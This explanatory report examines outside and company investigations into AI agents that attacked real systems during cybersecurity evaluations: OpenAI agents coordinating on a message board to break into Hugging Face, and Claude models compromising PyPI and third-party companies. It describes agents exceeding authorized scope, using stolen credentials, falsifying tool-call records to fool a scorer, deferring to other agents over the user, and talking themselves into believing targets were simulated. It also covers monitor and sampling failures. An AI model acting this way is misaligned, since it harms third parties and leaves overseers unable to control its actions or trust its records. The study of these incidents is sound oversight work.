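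Those omissions still matter for some questions. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym but redacted the exact number. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that used the board, but probably only a few percent of all the agents running. The share of board users is relevant to what these models do once other agents invite them to join an attack, and the share of all agents is relevant to how often a run ends in an attack.

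Some findings in the published report still come from the first selection. To check whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, the investigators examined between 10 and 30 transcripts drawn at random from the 285. Because all 285 showed signs of intrusion, the result probably describes agents heavily involved in the attack better than those only slightly involved.

### Altered, wiped and undated records

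The investigators counted at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool-call records. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier used for the count missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board.

The known falsifications were small, obvious tests, but this is only partly reassuring, since nobody would find a skillful one. Wijk and colleagues argue that these tests are far from tampering that removes all evidence of itself, and that if agents had gone that far, some intermediate cases should have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the classifiers would have caught the intermediate cases, and an earlier search for deceptive behavior had missed the falsified records entirely.

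The investigators considered it unlikely that agents had changed the message board in any way that mattered, partly because the agents had little reason to do so, but they could not rule it out. They found agents trying to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. However, OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. Agents had gained administrator access to the cluster running Artifactory by July 19, and the investigators had no transcripts from that part of the episode.

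The company could also have altered the records. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they depended on OpenAI's word because they could not retrieve data from its systems themselves. An outsider could check such a claim more directly if a company routinely stored a cryptographic hash of each log (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) where neither its staff nor its agents could reach it.

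Other records disappeared without anyone tampering with them. The agents' software containers sometimes reset, in waves, and each reset erased the latest part of an agent's transcript and the agent's memory of it. The messages it had posted in that time stayed on the board. One agent later found two of its own messages and reasoned about not remembering sending them. The investigators estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Their initial calculation gave 7.5%, which they thought was too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot judge the adjustment.

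Some transcripts also stop too early. Three of the 100 sampled messages were posted 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their author's transcript ended. In the last case, a background script may have kept posting after the agent stopped. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know why, and they did not examine the ends of those runs. As a result, they could not establish which methods of cheating the agents would have used when they submitted their work.

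The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing power. The investigators therefore looked for points where a transcript showed the real time, for instance because the agent had run a command that prints the date, and estimated the rest by assuming that the steps between two such points were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched these to within a few minutes.

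The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and most of the hidden ones were near another known time. Estimates for the start or end of a run can be hours off. The method is precise enough to show how quickly the attack grew on July 11, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first. A claim that one agent copied another therefore needs support from the agents' reasoning as well as from the estimated times.

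### Reading the logs with a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to finish it, so three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days.

They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. OpenAI provided free credits, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. At their request, the company also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work at first, so the company gave them access to Sol without the filters.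 They could not use the internal research model because OpenAI had locked it away.

Wijk and colleagues ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents for no benefit. Sol listed the most relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The human investigators read some of the passages and spot-checked the write-ups, but for three of the 12 searches they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis of the full set.

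The investigators caught several errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. The model that sorted messages by topic could not reliably distinguish plans to tamper with transcripts from plans to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

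The investigators were also concerned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first write-up had, if anything, overstated the problem. It argued that the agent who proposed the change had approval from the others on the message board, and for all it knew might have had the repository owner's approval too.

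Neither write-up contained an outright lie, and the investigators had no specific evidence that Sol played down the behavior on purpose, but they could not rule it out. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognized as unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to cover for them. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed one. A model from another developer would also have made mistakes, but it would not have been reviewing the conduct of its own copies.

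These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The count of entries on the message board doesn't depend on Sol's judgment. The investigators sorted messages into types with fixed text-matching rules, although AI agents wrote many of the rules. A human can easily confirm a match between a message and the exact action that wrote it. The figure of 700 attackers, by contrast, comes from one of Sol's searches. The weaknesses matter most when a search finds nothing. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found three to six that briefly considered it and none that tried. If Sol overlooks half of such cases, there could be a few warnings that nobody has seen.

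Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but they also write that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

### How Anthropic missed a fourth incident

Anthropic had to look for incidents without knowing whether there were any, while the METR and Redwood Research investigators already knew of an attack and needed its records. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first statement, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents.

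Anthropic's July scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, because the AI agents it relied on to search for transcripts overlooked them. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR's planned review. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months older than the earliest of the others. Claude had apparently never received this transcript in July, so reading the other 141,006 more carefully would not have revealed the incident.

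At both companies, the gap was found because outsiders were involved. At OpenAI, the investigators tested the data and found it incomplete. At Anthropic, METR had not yet examined anything when staff, putting the records together for it, found transcripts they had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

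Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the scan. If the scan catches each incident with probability r, it catches all four with probability r^4, which is below 5% only when r is below about 0.47. Catching all four therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a scan that would miss more than about half of all incidents. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

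A random check of the unflagged transcripts would not settle the matter either. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the remaining 472 million or so and found no incident. By the rule of three, they could say that incidents made up less than 0.03% of the total, but 0.03% of 472 million is still about 140,000 transcripts. Random sampling works well for measuring how much of a common activity is missing, as with the message board, but for very rare events an investigator has to search for specific signs and will miss incidents without them.

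The same arithmetic helps explain why the incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic admitted at the end of August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. The four incidents involved seven runs. If the sample had covered 1% of runs, for example, the chance of including any of the seven would have been about 7%.

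Anthropic also found that a reviewer can accept a transcript's account of events. It tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The large scan did find that incident, so not every AI reviewer fails this way, but the scan relies on Claude to assess 9.2 million transcripts and may be prone to the same error.

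In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents, so they do not contradict the result of the September scan, which covers only incidents "of similar or worse severity". But Anthropic decided which cases met that standard. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, so METR can check some of those decisions.

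## Inferring motive from what the agents wrote

In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning and concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn about the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Both explanations describe cheating, but they differ on whether the agents lacked the answer itself or a way to make the scorer accept it.

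### From an impossible task to an attack

The investigators' inference starts with the benchmark, ExploitGym. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the flaw named in the task cannot get an attacker to the flag. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. After many hours, it concluded that the rest of the program never used the output of the flawed part, so attacking that part could not reveal the flag. In its first message, the agent asked for ideas.

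Agents found that they could get the flag without using the flaw. Within an hour of that message, another agent suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags by a formula that anyone could work out from published information. A third agent later extracted a real flag from its own target program and confirmed that it matched the formula. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents developed this universal cheat in less than four hours.

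The agents did not trust it, however. They had been told to use only the named flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. They had also concluded from the ExploitGym paper, wrongly in OpenAI's case, that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag.

These agents, then, lacked a way to make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues believe that most of the activity on the board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack came from projects with this aim. Hugging Face became a target because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about the scorer.

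Much of this chain can be checked without trusting the agents' private reasoning. The benchmark's code contains the flag formula, OpenAI knows what its scorer checked, and the agents discussed their mistaken belief in messages to one another. The last step, that they attacked Hugging Face because of what they lacked, depends much more on their private reasoning.

### What the theft of answers leaves unexplained

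The best evidence for the investigators' explanation is that agents tried not to see the answer. They called an agent "poisoned" if the computed flag had appeared in its transcript, because they expected the scorer to find the first appearance and disqualify that agent. Some warned new arrivals not to look at the answer, which they would have had no reason to do if they were trying to steal it.

Agents also gave up their own chances of passing to learn about the scorer. An experiment returned information only after the agent running it had submitted its work and stopped, so that agent could not use the result. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated because ending its run would forfeit its own chance, then wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed these experiments removed its own test minutes before submitting because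 it decided the risk to its task was too great.

OpenAI's first explanation is defensible if "solution" means a worked exploit rather than the flag. An agent that already had the flag would still want such an exploit, because one that used the named flaw would satisfy even a scorer that read transcripts. This defense works for tasks that are hard but possible, but it works badly for impossible tasks, which have no such exploit to steal. Many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible.

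The tasks that agents discussed on the board were mostly among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. But an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The makers' estimate implies roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks, more than the 198 unsolved ones, possibly because models had obtained some flags through other flaws and OpenAI's scorer had accepted them.

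The two explanations are easier to reconcile if the agents' aims changed over time. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already trying to fetch material about their tasks from Hugging Face on July 8, the day the main board began. OpenAI's August post describes an agent that was looking for ExploitGym solutions on July 9 when it came across the application on Modal and searched it for an earlier run that might have solved its task. The search for answers helps explain how agents came to look at outside services, but it explains much less about July 11, when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face although most already had a flag that would have passed.

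The August post contains both explanations without reconciling them, since it still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident.

### Counting motives

Wijk and colleagues also tried to count the agents' motives. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on July 11, the busiest hour for joining, and label every reason it found, so an agent could have several.

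| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
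| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels barely distinguish the two explanations, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have received both of the two most common labels. The second label is also ambiguous, because an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy its exploit or to see what the scorer had accepted.

Sol then assigned each agent a main motive. It labeled about 60% as wanting to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators often found these two motives hard to separate and did not have time to check the labels carefully. If a third of the first group belonged in the second, the split would be about 40% to 50%, and the second motive would be more common. The agents' efforts to avoid seeing the flag are better evidence of motive than these percentages.

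There may also be no single main motive. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that logs from earlier attempts at its exact task might contain new ideas, even if all those attempts had failed. It added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

The agent that had directed much of the work on the board also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the servers running the ExploitGym programs. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, while noting that there probably wasn't one. When they found nothing, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. That is what one would expect if it had wanted the connection rather than Hugging Face's data, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may just have run out of budget.

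### Knowing that it was out of bounds

The agents do not seem to have mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. In a small random sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many statements that the activity was unintended, and no agent that decided the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that was sincerely mistaken or making excuses for itself would have no reason to write that, so such an admission is much stronger evidence of what the agent knew than "this is a simulation" would be.

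Agents rarely respected the limits of the task, even when they recognized them. One agent justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen credentials.

Some agents set odd limits on what they would do. One found that it could send email from the compromised application on Modal and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but first sought consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The objecting agent used the same name as the one that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials and later devised the first successful exploit against the platform.

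A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that noticed malicious datasets uploaded by another agent, judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Neither they nor OpenAI counted the refusals, but they must have been rare among the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time. More than 90% of those agents joined the attack, so at most 53 stayed out, and some of these may have been busy with other projects. Still, the refusals show that knowing about the board and the attack did not make a model certain to join.

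The few agents that considered telling a human did not do so. Wijk and colleagues relied on Sol to summarize the agents' reasons. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, including one that wrote "We can notify? No user." Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that had seen a private key in the logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment. Because these agents had no user to talk to, their silence is weaker evidence of concealment than it would be in a conversation with a person, though none of them looked for another way to report the problem.

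### Hiding from the scorer

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and an earlier count with looser criteria found around half. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why, the reason was to fool the scorer, not a person. OpenAI also reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". The two findings are not fully independent, because OpenAI used the outside investigation to prepare its report.

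The agents' behavior supports their stated reason. They wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, where they discussed cheating openly. To deceive a person who could read the whole transcript, they would have had to hide their reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents assumed that the scorer would ignore their chains of thought. They suggest, as one possible reason, that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to worry about a scorer reading them.

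The agents were not completely open with everyone else, though. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check blocked their next step. Their clearest attempts to mislead people, such as giving malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, were aimed at Hugging Face and other outside targets. One agent also considered keeping a method from the other agents, apparently because wider use might lead someone to fix the weakness it exploited.

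Knowing why an agent altered a transcript helps predict what it will do next, but the reason matters less to investigators, who have to work from the same altered record whether the agent meant to fool them or a program.

### What the benchmark and cooperation training explain

OpenAI asked the investigators whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehavior, and they concluded that it had. Impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks concerned existing software, agents often wanted to download other versions of it or find instructions online, which led them to Artifactory and from there to the message board.

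Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The incident makes it more plausible that an impossible task can lead a model to go beyond what it is allowed to do, even without a thousand other agents encouraging it.

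Impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. If OpenAI had spread even 20,000 of its agents evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 would have had an impossible one, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board. Many of the others may have stopped before finding the board, since agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Agents with an impossible task could also have given up, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely did.

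Training to cooperate may explain why agents helped one another once they met. A researcher at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in this training could use an official tool to delegate parts of their task to a small number of others. The message board connected agents with unfamiliar agents that had different tasks, but an agent might still have treated a request from one of them as a legitimate instruction.

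Some agents seem to have deferred in this way. One that was reluctant to risk its own run wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." According to OpenAI, another paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and a different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents like these were partly following orders, and neither a wish for answers nor a wish to understand the scorer describes their motive well.

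But deference does not make the attack an innocent misunderstanding. At least one agent noted that its task did not tell it to help others and that the board was therefore risky. Agents also knew that the requests came from other agents, not the user. Cooperation training helps explain why they listened to each other, but not why so many went ahead after recognizing that the user had authorized something else.

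### How far to trust the written reasoning

Readers of the published report can see only a small part of the evidence about motive. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others, sometimes noting where they were unsure what the agent had meant. AI agents had selected most of the passages the investigators read.

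Researchers had warned before the incident that this kind of evidence might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, called monitoring written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehavior than watching its actions and outputs alone, but noted concerns that changes in training or further scaling could reduce this advantage.

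How much to trust the agents' written reasoning depends on the kind of statement. Their statements about the scorer fit what they did, including actions that lost them their own runs. What they wrote about ethics predicted their behavior poorly, because many called the attack wrong and joined it anyway. A stated plan is also easier to check than a disposition, because an agent has to work out a long plan somewhere, usually in writing, but can be indifferent to a third party's interests without writing about it.

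The absence of a stated motive is harder to interpret. Suppose ten agents had planned to deceive OpenAI's staff and each had an even chance of writing this down. The chance that none of them would is one in 1,024, so finding no such plan in about 1,300 transcripts would be good evidence that the motive was at least uncommon. But this calculation assumes that the agents' chances of writing down the plan were independent. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so if training had taught that model to leave out such thoughts, all of those agents could have done so. Sol might also have missed the relevant passages.

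An earlier OpenAI study gave some reason to think that models could not easily keep their thoughts out of the record. It found that several leading models had little control over their chains of thought, and that more training after the initial phase and more time to think reduced that control further. The agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned at great length, which on this evidence would have made their thoughts harder to disguise.

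But OpenAI also found that larger models controlled their chains of thought somewhat better, with the effect tapering off as size increased. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade as AI advances, and counts investigating incidents as part of oversight. If models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, an investigator with a complete transcript could still lack much of the reasoning behind an attack.

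The ability to reason silently does not show that the agents in July hid their motives, and they wrote down a great deal that was incriminating. But neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators published a measure of how much the internal research model could work out without writing, so readers cannot tell how much its transcripts might leave out.

The obvious way to test the investigators' explanation would be to take an agent that already had the flag and tell it the scorer would check nothing else. If it had been trying to get a cheat past the scorer, it should submit the flag and stop. If it kept attacking Hugging Face, loyalty to the group or some other motive would look more important. Nobody outside OpenAI could try this on the internal research model, and the company said its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's response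 would not show what the internal model would have done. The agreed scope of their work also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances.

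## Re-running an episode with the evidence changed

Unlike OpenAI's internal research model, the Claude models behind Anthropic's four incidents were still available for testing. In the weeks after the July disclosure, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models many times, often after editing what the models had seen. The results led the company to abandon much of its first explanation.

### The July explanation and its withdrawal

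All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises that the outside firm Irregular built. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, which was untrue, and did not tell them which systems were off limits.

Mythos 5's exercise contained a document in which a fictional company asked its developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI for the company to install. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, for which it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and looked for money to pay for one. Once the package was online, 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live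 database.

Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it came across the real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The exercise shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, so the model searched neighboring addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

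In July Anthropic knew of only the first three incidents and traced them to the false statement in the instructions that there was no internet access. It said Claude had therefore assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeated that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". Axios later corrected the story to make clear that the models had not escaped from their test environment, but it had no comparable way to check what Mythos 5 believed.

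The July post already contained evidence against this explanation. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic criticized how far the model had gone but treated its belief as genuine. By August 31 the company suspected motivated reasoning and said it had not fully determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the environment was real. On September 9 it withdrew the claim about belief and described Claude's reasoning as biased toward concluding that it was in a simulation.

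The fourth incident also fits the July explanation poorly. The early Opus 4.6 had read the same false statement but never described its surroundings as simulated. It attacked because it assumed the machines belonged to the exercise. A model could therefore attack without believing it was in a simulation, so it is unclear how much that belief influenced Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 may have sincerely mistaken the internet for a replica, and would have stopped if it had learned otherwise. It may instead have arrived at the belief because it needed a reason to continue, which is motivated reasoning. Or it may have been indifferent to harm and would have done the same whatever it believed.

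### The same evidence without its context

Anthropic's researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. They showed the result of each tool call to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. In the original run, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. In its reasoning, the model described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in 27%. Three of the run's 1,881 actions would be less than 0.2%, so these percentages apparently refer to a smaller set of roughly 270.

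This rules out the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 could not tell the difference. But the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies to judge the evidence, whereas the original model was working on a task and did not have to mention the matter. The copies also hadn't read that there was no internet access.

A model that had read these instructions had reason to doubt at first that it was on the real internet. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such result, the odds would still favor a simulation by about 50 to 1. After seven, they would favor the real internet, because 2^7 is 128, which is more than 99. A reasonable starting assumption can therefore explain why a model dismissed the first few realistic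 results, but not why it dismissed hundreds, unless they all had a common explanation.

Mythos 5 explained signs that it was on the real internet by imagining a better and better replica. After finding several genuine web domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. No tool result could have refuted this idea, because a perfect replica would produce the same results as the real internet. Mythos 5 never tested the idea systematically.

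### Questions in the middle of the run

The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online around action 1,400. A sincere but mistaken model should have become more suspicious over that period, because most of what it saw pointed to the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a similar shift when it questioned Mythos 5 about a different attack.

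Acknowledgments rose again late in the run, to about 40%, just after the software replaced earlier text with a summary for the second time. The software does this when a run exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, so the event had nothing to do with PyPI. The rise suggests that Mythos 5's confidence may have depended on having its own earlier arguments in view. But the first replacement had the opposite effect, and two events are too few to establish a pattern.

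Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27%, still a minority, when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. The audience has no bearing on whether PyPI is real, so a purely sincere error does not easily explain this difference. The difference is consistent with a model that has doubts and hides some of them from its operators. But a promise of privacy may also suggest that there is something to confess, and Anthropic found that question wording influenced the answers in general.

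Some of the model's answers included a hedge, such as a 10% chance of real harm. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it took the hedge back in 56% of cases and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

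These retreats are the best evidence of motivated reasoning among the answers. The challenge gave Mythos 5 a reason to stop but no new information about its surroundings, and its estimate moved in the direction that let it continue. The exchange also shows that a model can be both reckless and sincere. If Mythos 5 really saw a 5% chance that it was about to release malware to the public, it should not have gone ahead, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

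### Hints, a plain statement and a reminder

These answers are all self-reports. To test whether the model's beliefs affected its actions, the researchers restarted the run at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring the network, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. They edited the evidence it could see, for example by adding certificate details that looked either genuine or fake, and let it take five more turns.

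In re-runs from action 67, the genuine-looking details raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Mythos 5 still went outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, whether the evidence looked genuine, looked fake or was unedited. In one run it noted that it seemed to be dealing with either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

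The 88% includes runs in which Mythos 5 merely hedged, so it is weaker evidence of indifference than it may appear. If the new details had raised the model's estimate from 1% to 5%, it would have mentioned the possibility and still sincerely expected to do no harm. Its answers to a further question also suggest that the details changed what it mentioned more than what it was convinced of. When the researchers asked at the end of the re-runs whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said that they would or might in 17% of cases after the genuine-looking details, 10% with no edits and 3% after the fake-looking ones, though the margins of error were wide.

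The researchers then added one line to a tool result, stating that the host was live on the public internet and "not a range replica" (a range is a simulated network for security exercises). After reading this, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of the re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

A model that didn't care whether its target was real would have carried on, so the fact that Mythos 5 stopped is the best evidence that the difference between real and simulated targets affected its behavior. But an ordinary network tool wouldn't report that a host isn't a replica, so Mythos 5 may have taken the line as a message from whoever was running the exercise, and stopped because it thought someone was watching. A more realistic edit, such as a reply from a PyPI administrator, would have made the test more convincing.

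The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 in a user message that only systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. A belief that PyPI was simulated would not excuse continuing after the reminder, because the reminder ruled out every system the task had not named, simulated or not.

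Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity are enough to override an instruction. But the turns after the reminder apparently came from the original run, which had no reminder. A restarted model therefore saw a transcript in which it had already ignored the instruction up to three times, and it may have kept ignoring it to stay consistent. A better test would let the restarted model write those turns itself after seeing the reminder.

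Motivated reasoning explains the results as a whole better than either alternative. A purely sincere model would have no reason to change its answer for a private audience, and a purely indifferent one would have no reason to stop at a single line. But each of these results has another possible explanation, and a mixture is also possible, in which Mythos 5 started with an honest mistake and protected it once its plan depended on it. Anthropic suspects that training may have contributed to such a mistake, since many of the model's training tasks really are simulations.

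### A model that knew and a model that stopped

The researchers could test a clearer question with Opus 4.7 because the model openly treated the company as real. When they asked during the attack whether the company was a real, operating business, it answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. It usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise.

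Opus 4.7 held back when a notice in the company's own system or, separately, a message from the user suggested that nobody had authorized the attack. Further proof that the company was real, a domain registration record showing a business several years old, did not make it hold back.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Any contact with the company's system |
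|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record of a real business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are easier to interpret than those for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7's statements about its situation are consistent with what changed its behavior. The model seems to have been sincerely mistaken about whether it had permission.

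Opus 4.7 was also careless, questioning who owned the system or whether it was allowed in during only 1.5% of re-runs. When the researchers asked it to assign probabilities, it gave an average of 25% to the possibility that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, which is high enough that it should have asked before going in. When they asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none, but they had also asked in the same message what it should do if it could not point to a specific grant, which strongly suggested the answer.

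The internal research model did more to find out where it was. After its target disappeared, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens of reasoning and ran a series of experiments to determine whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It had classified 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system. Fresh copies of the model, shown each item separately, classified 66% that way. When the researchers replayed the period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted to bias when the researchers suggested it. All of its answers conceded the point at least in part, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real.

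This model later recognized the name of a real company and broke off its attack. When the researchers restarted the model at the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs. This result did not support Anthropic's view in July that the model's behavior was an encouraging sign. The model was the most recent of the three then known to be involved, and Anthropic had written that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it wanted more testing.

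The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 95% chance within about 530. If each decision to continue made the next more likely, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth. In either case, the original transcript was misleading about what the model usually did at that point, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed this.

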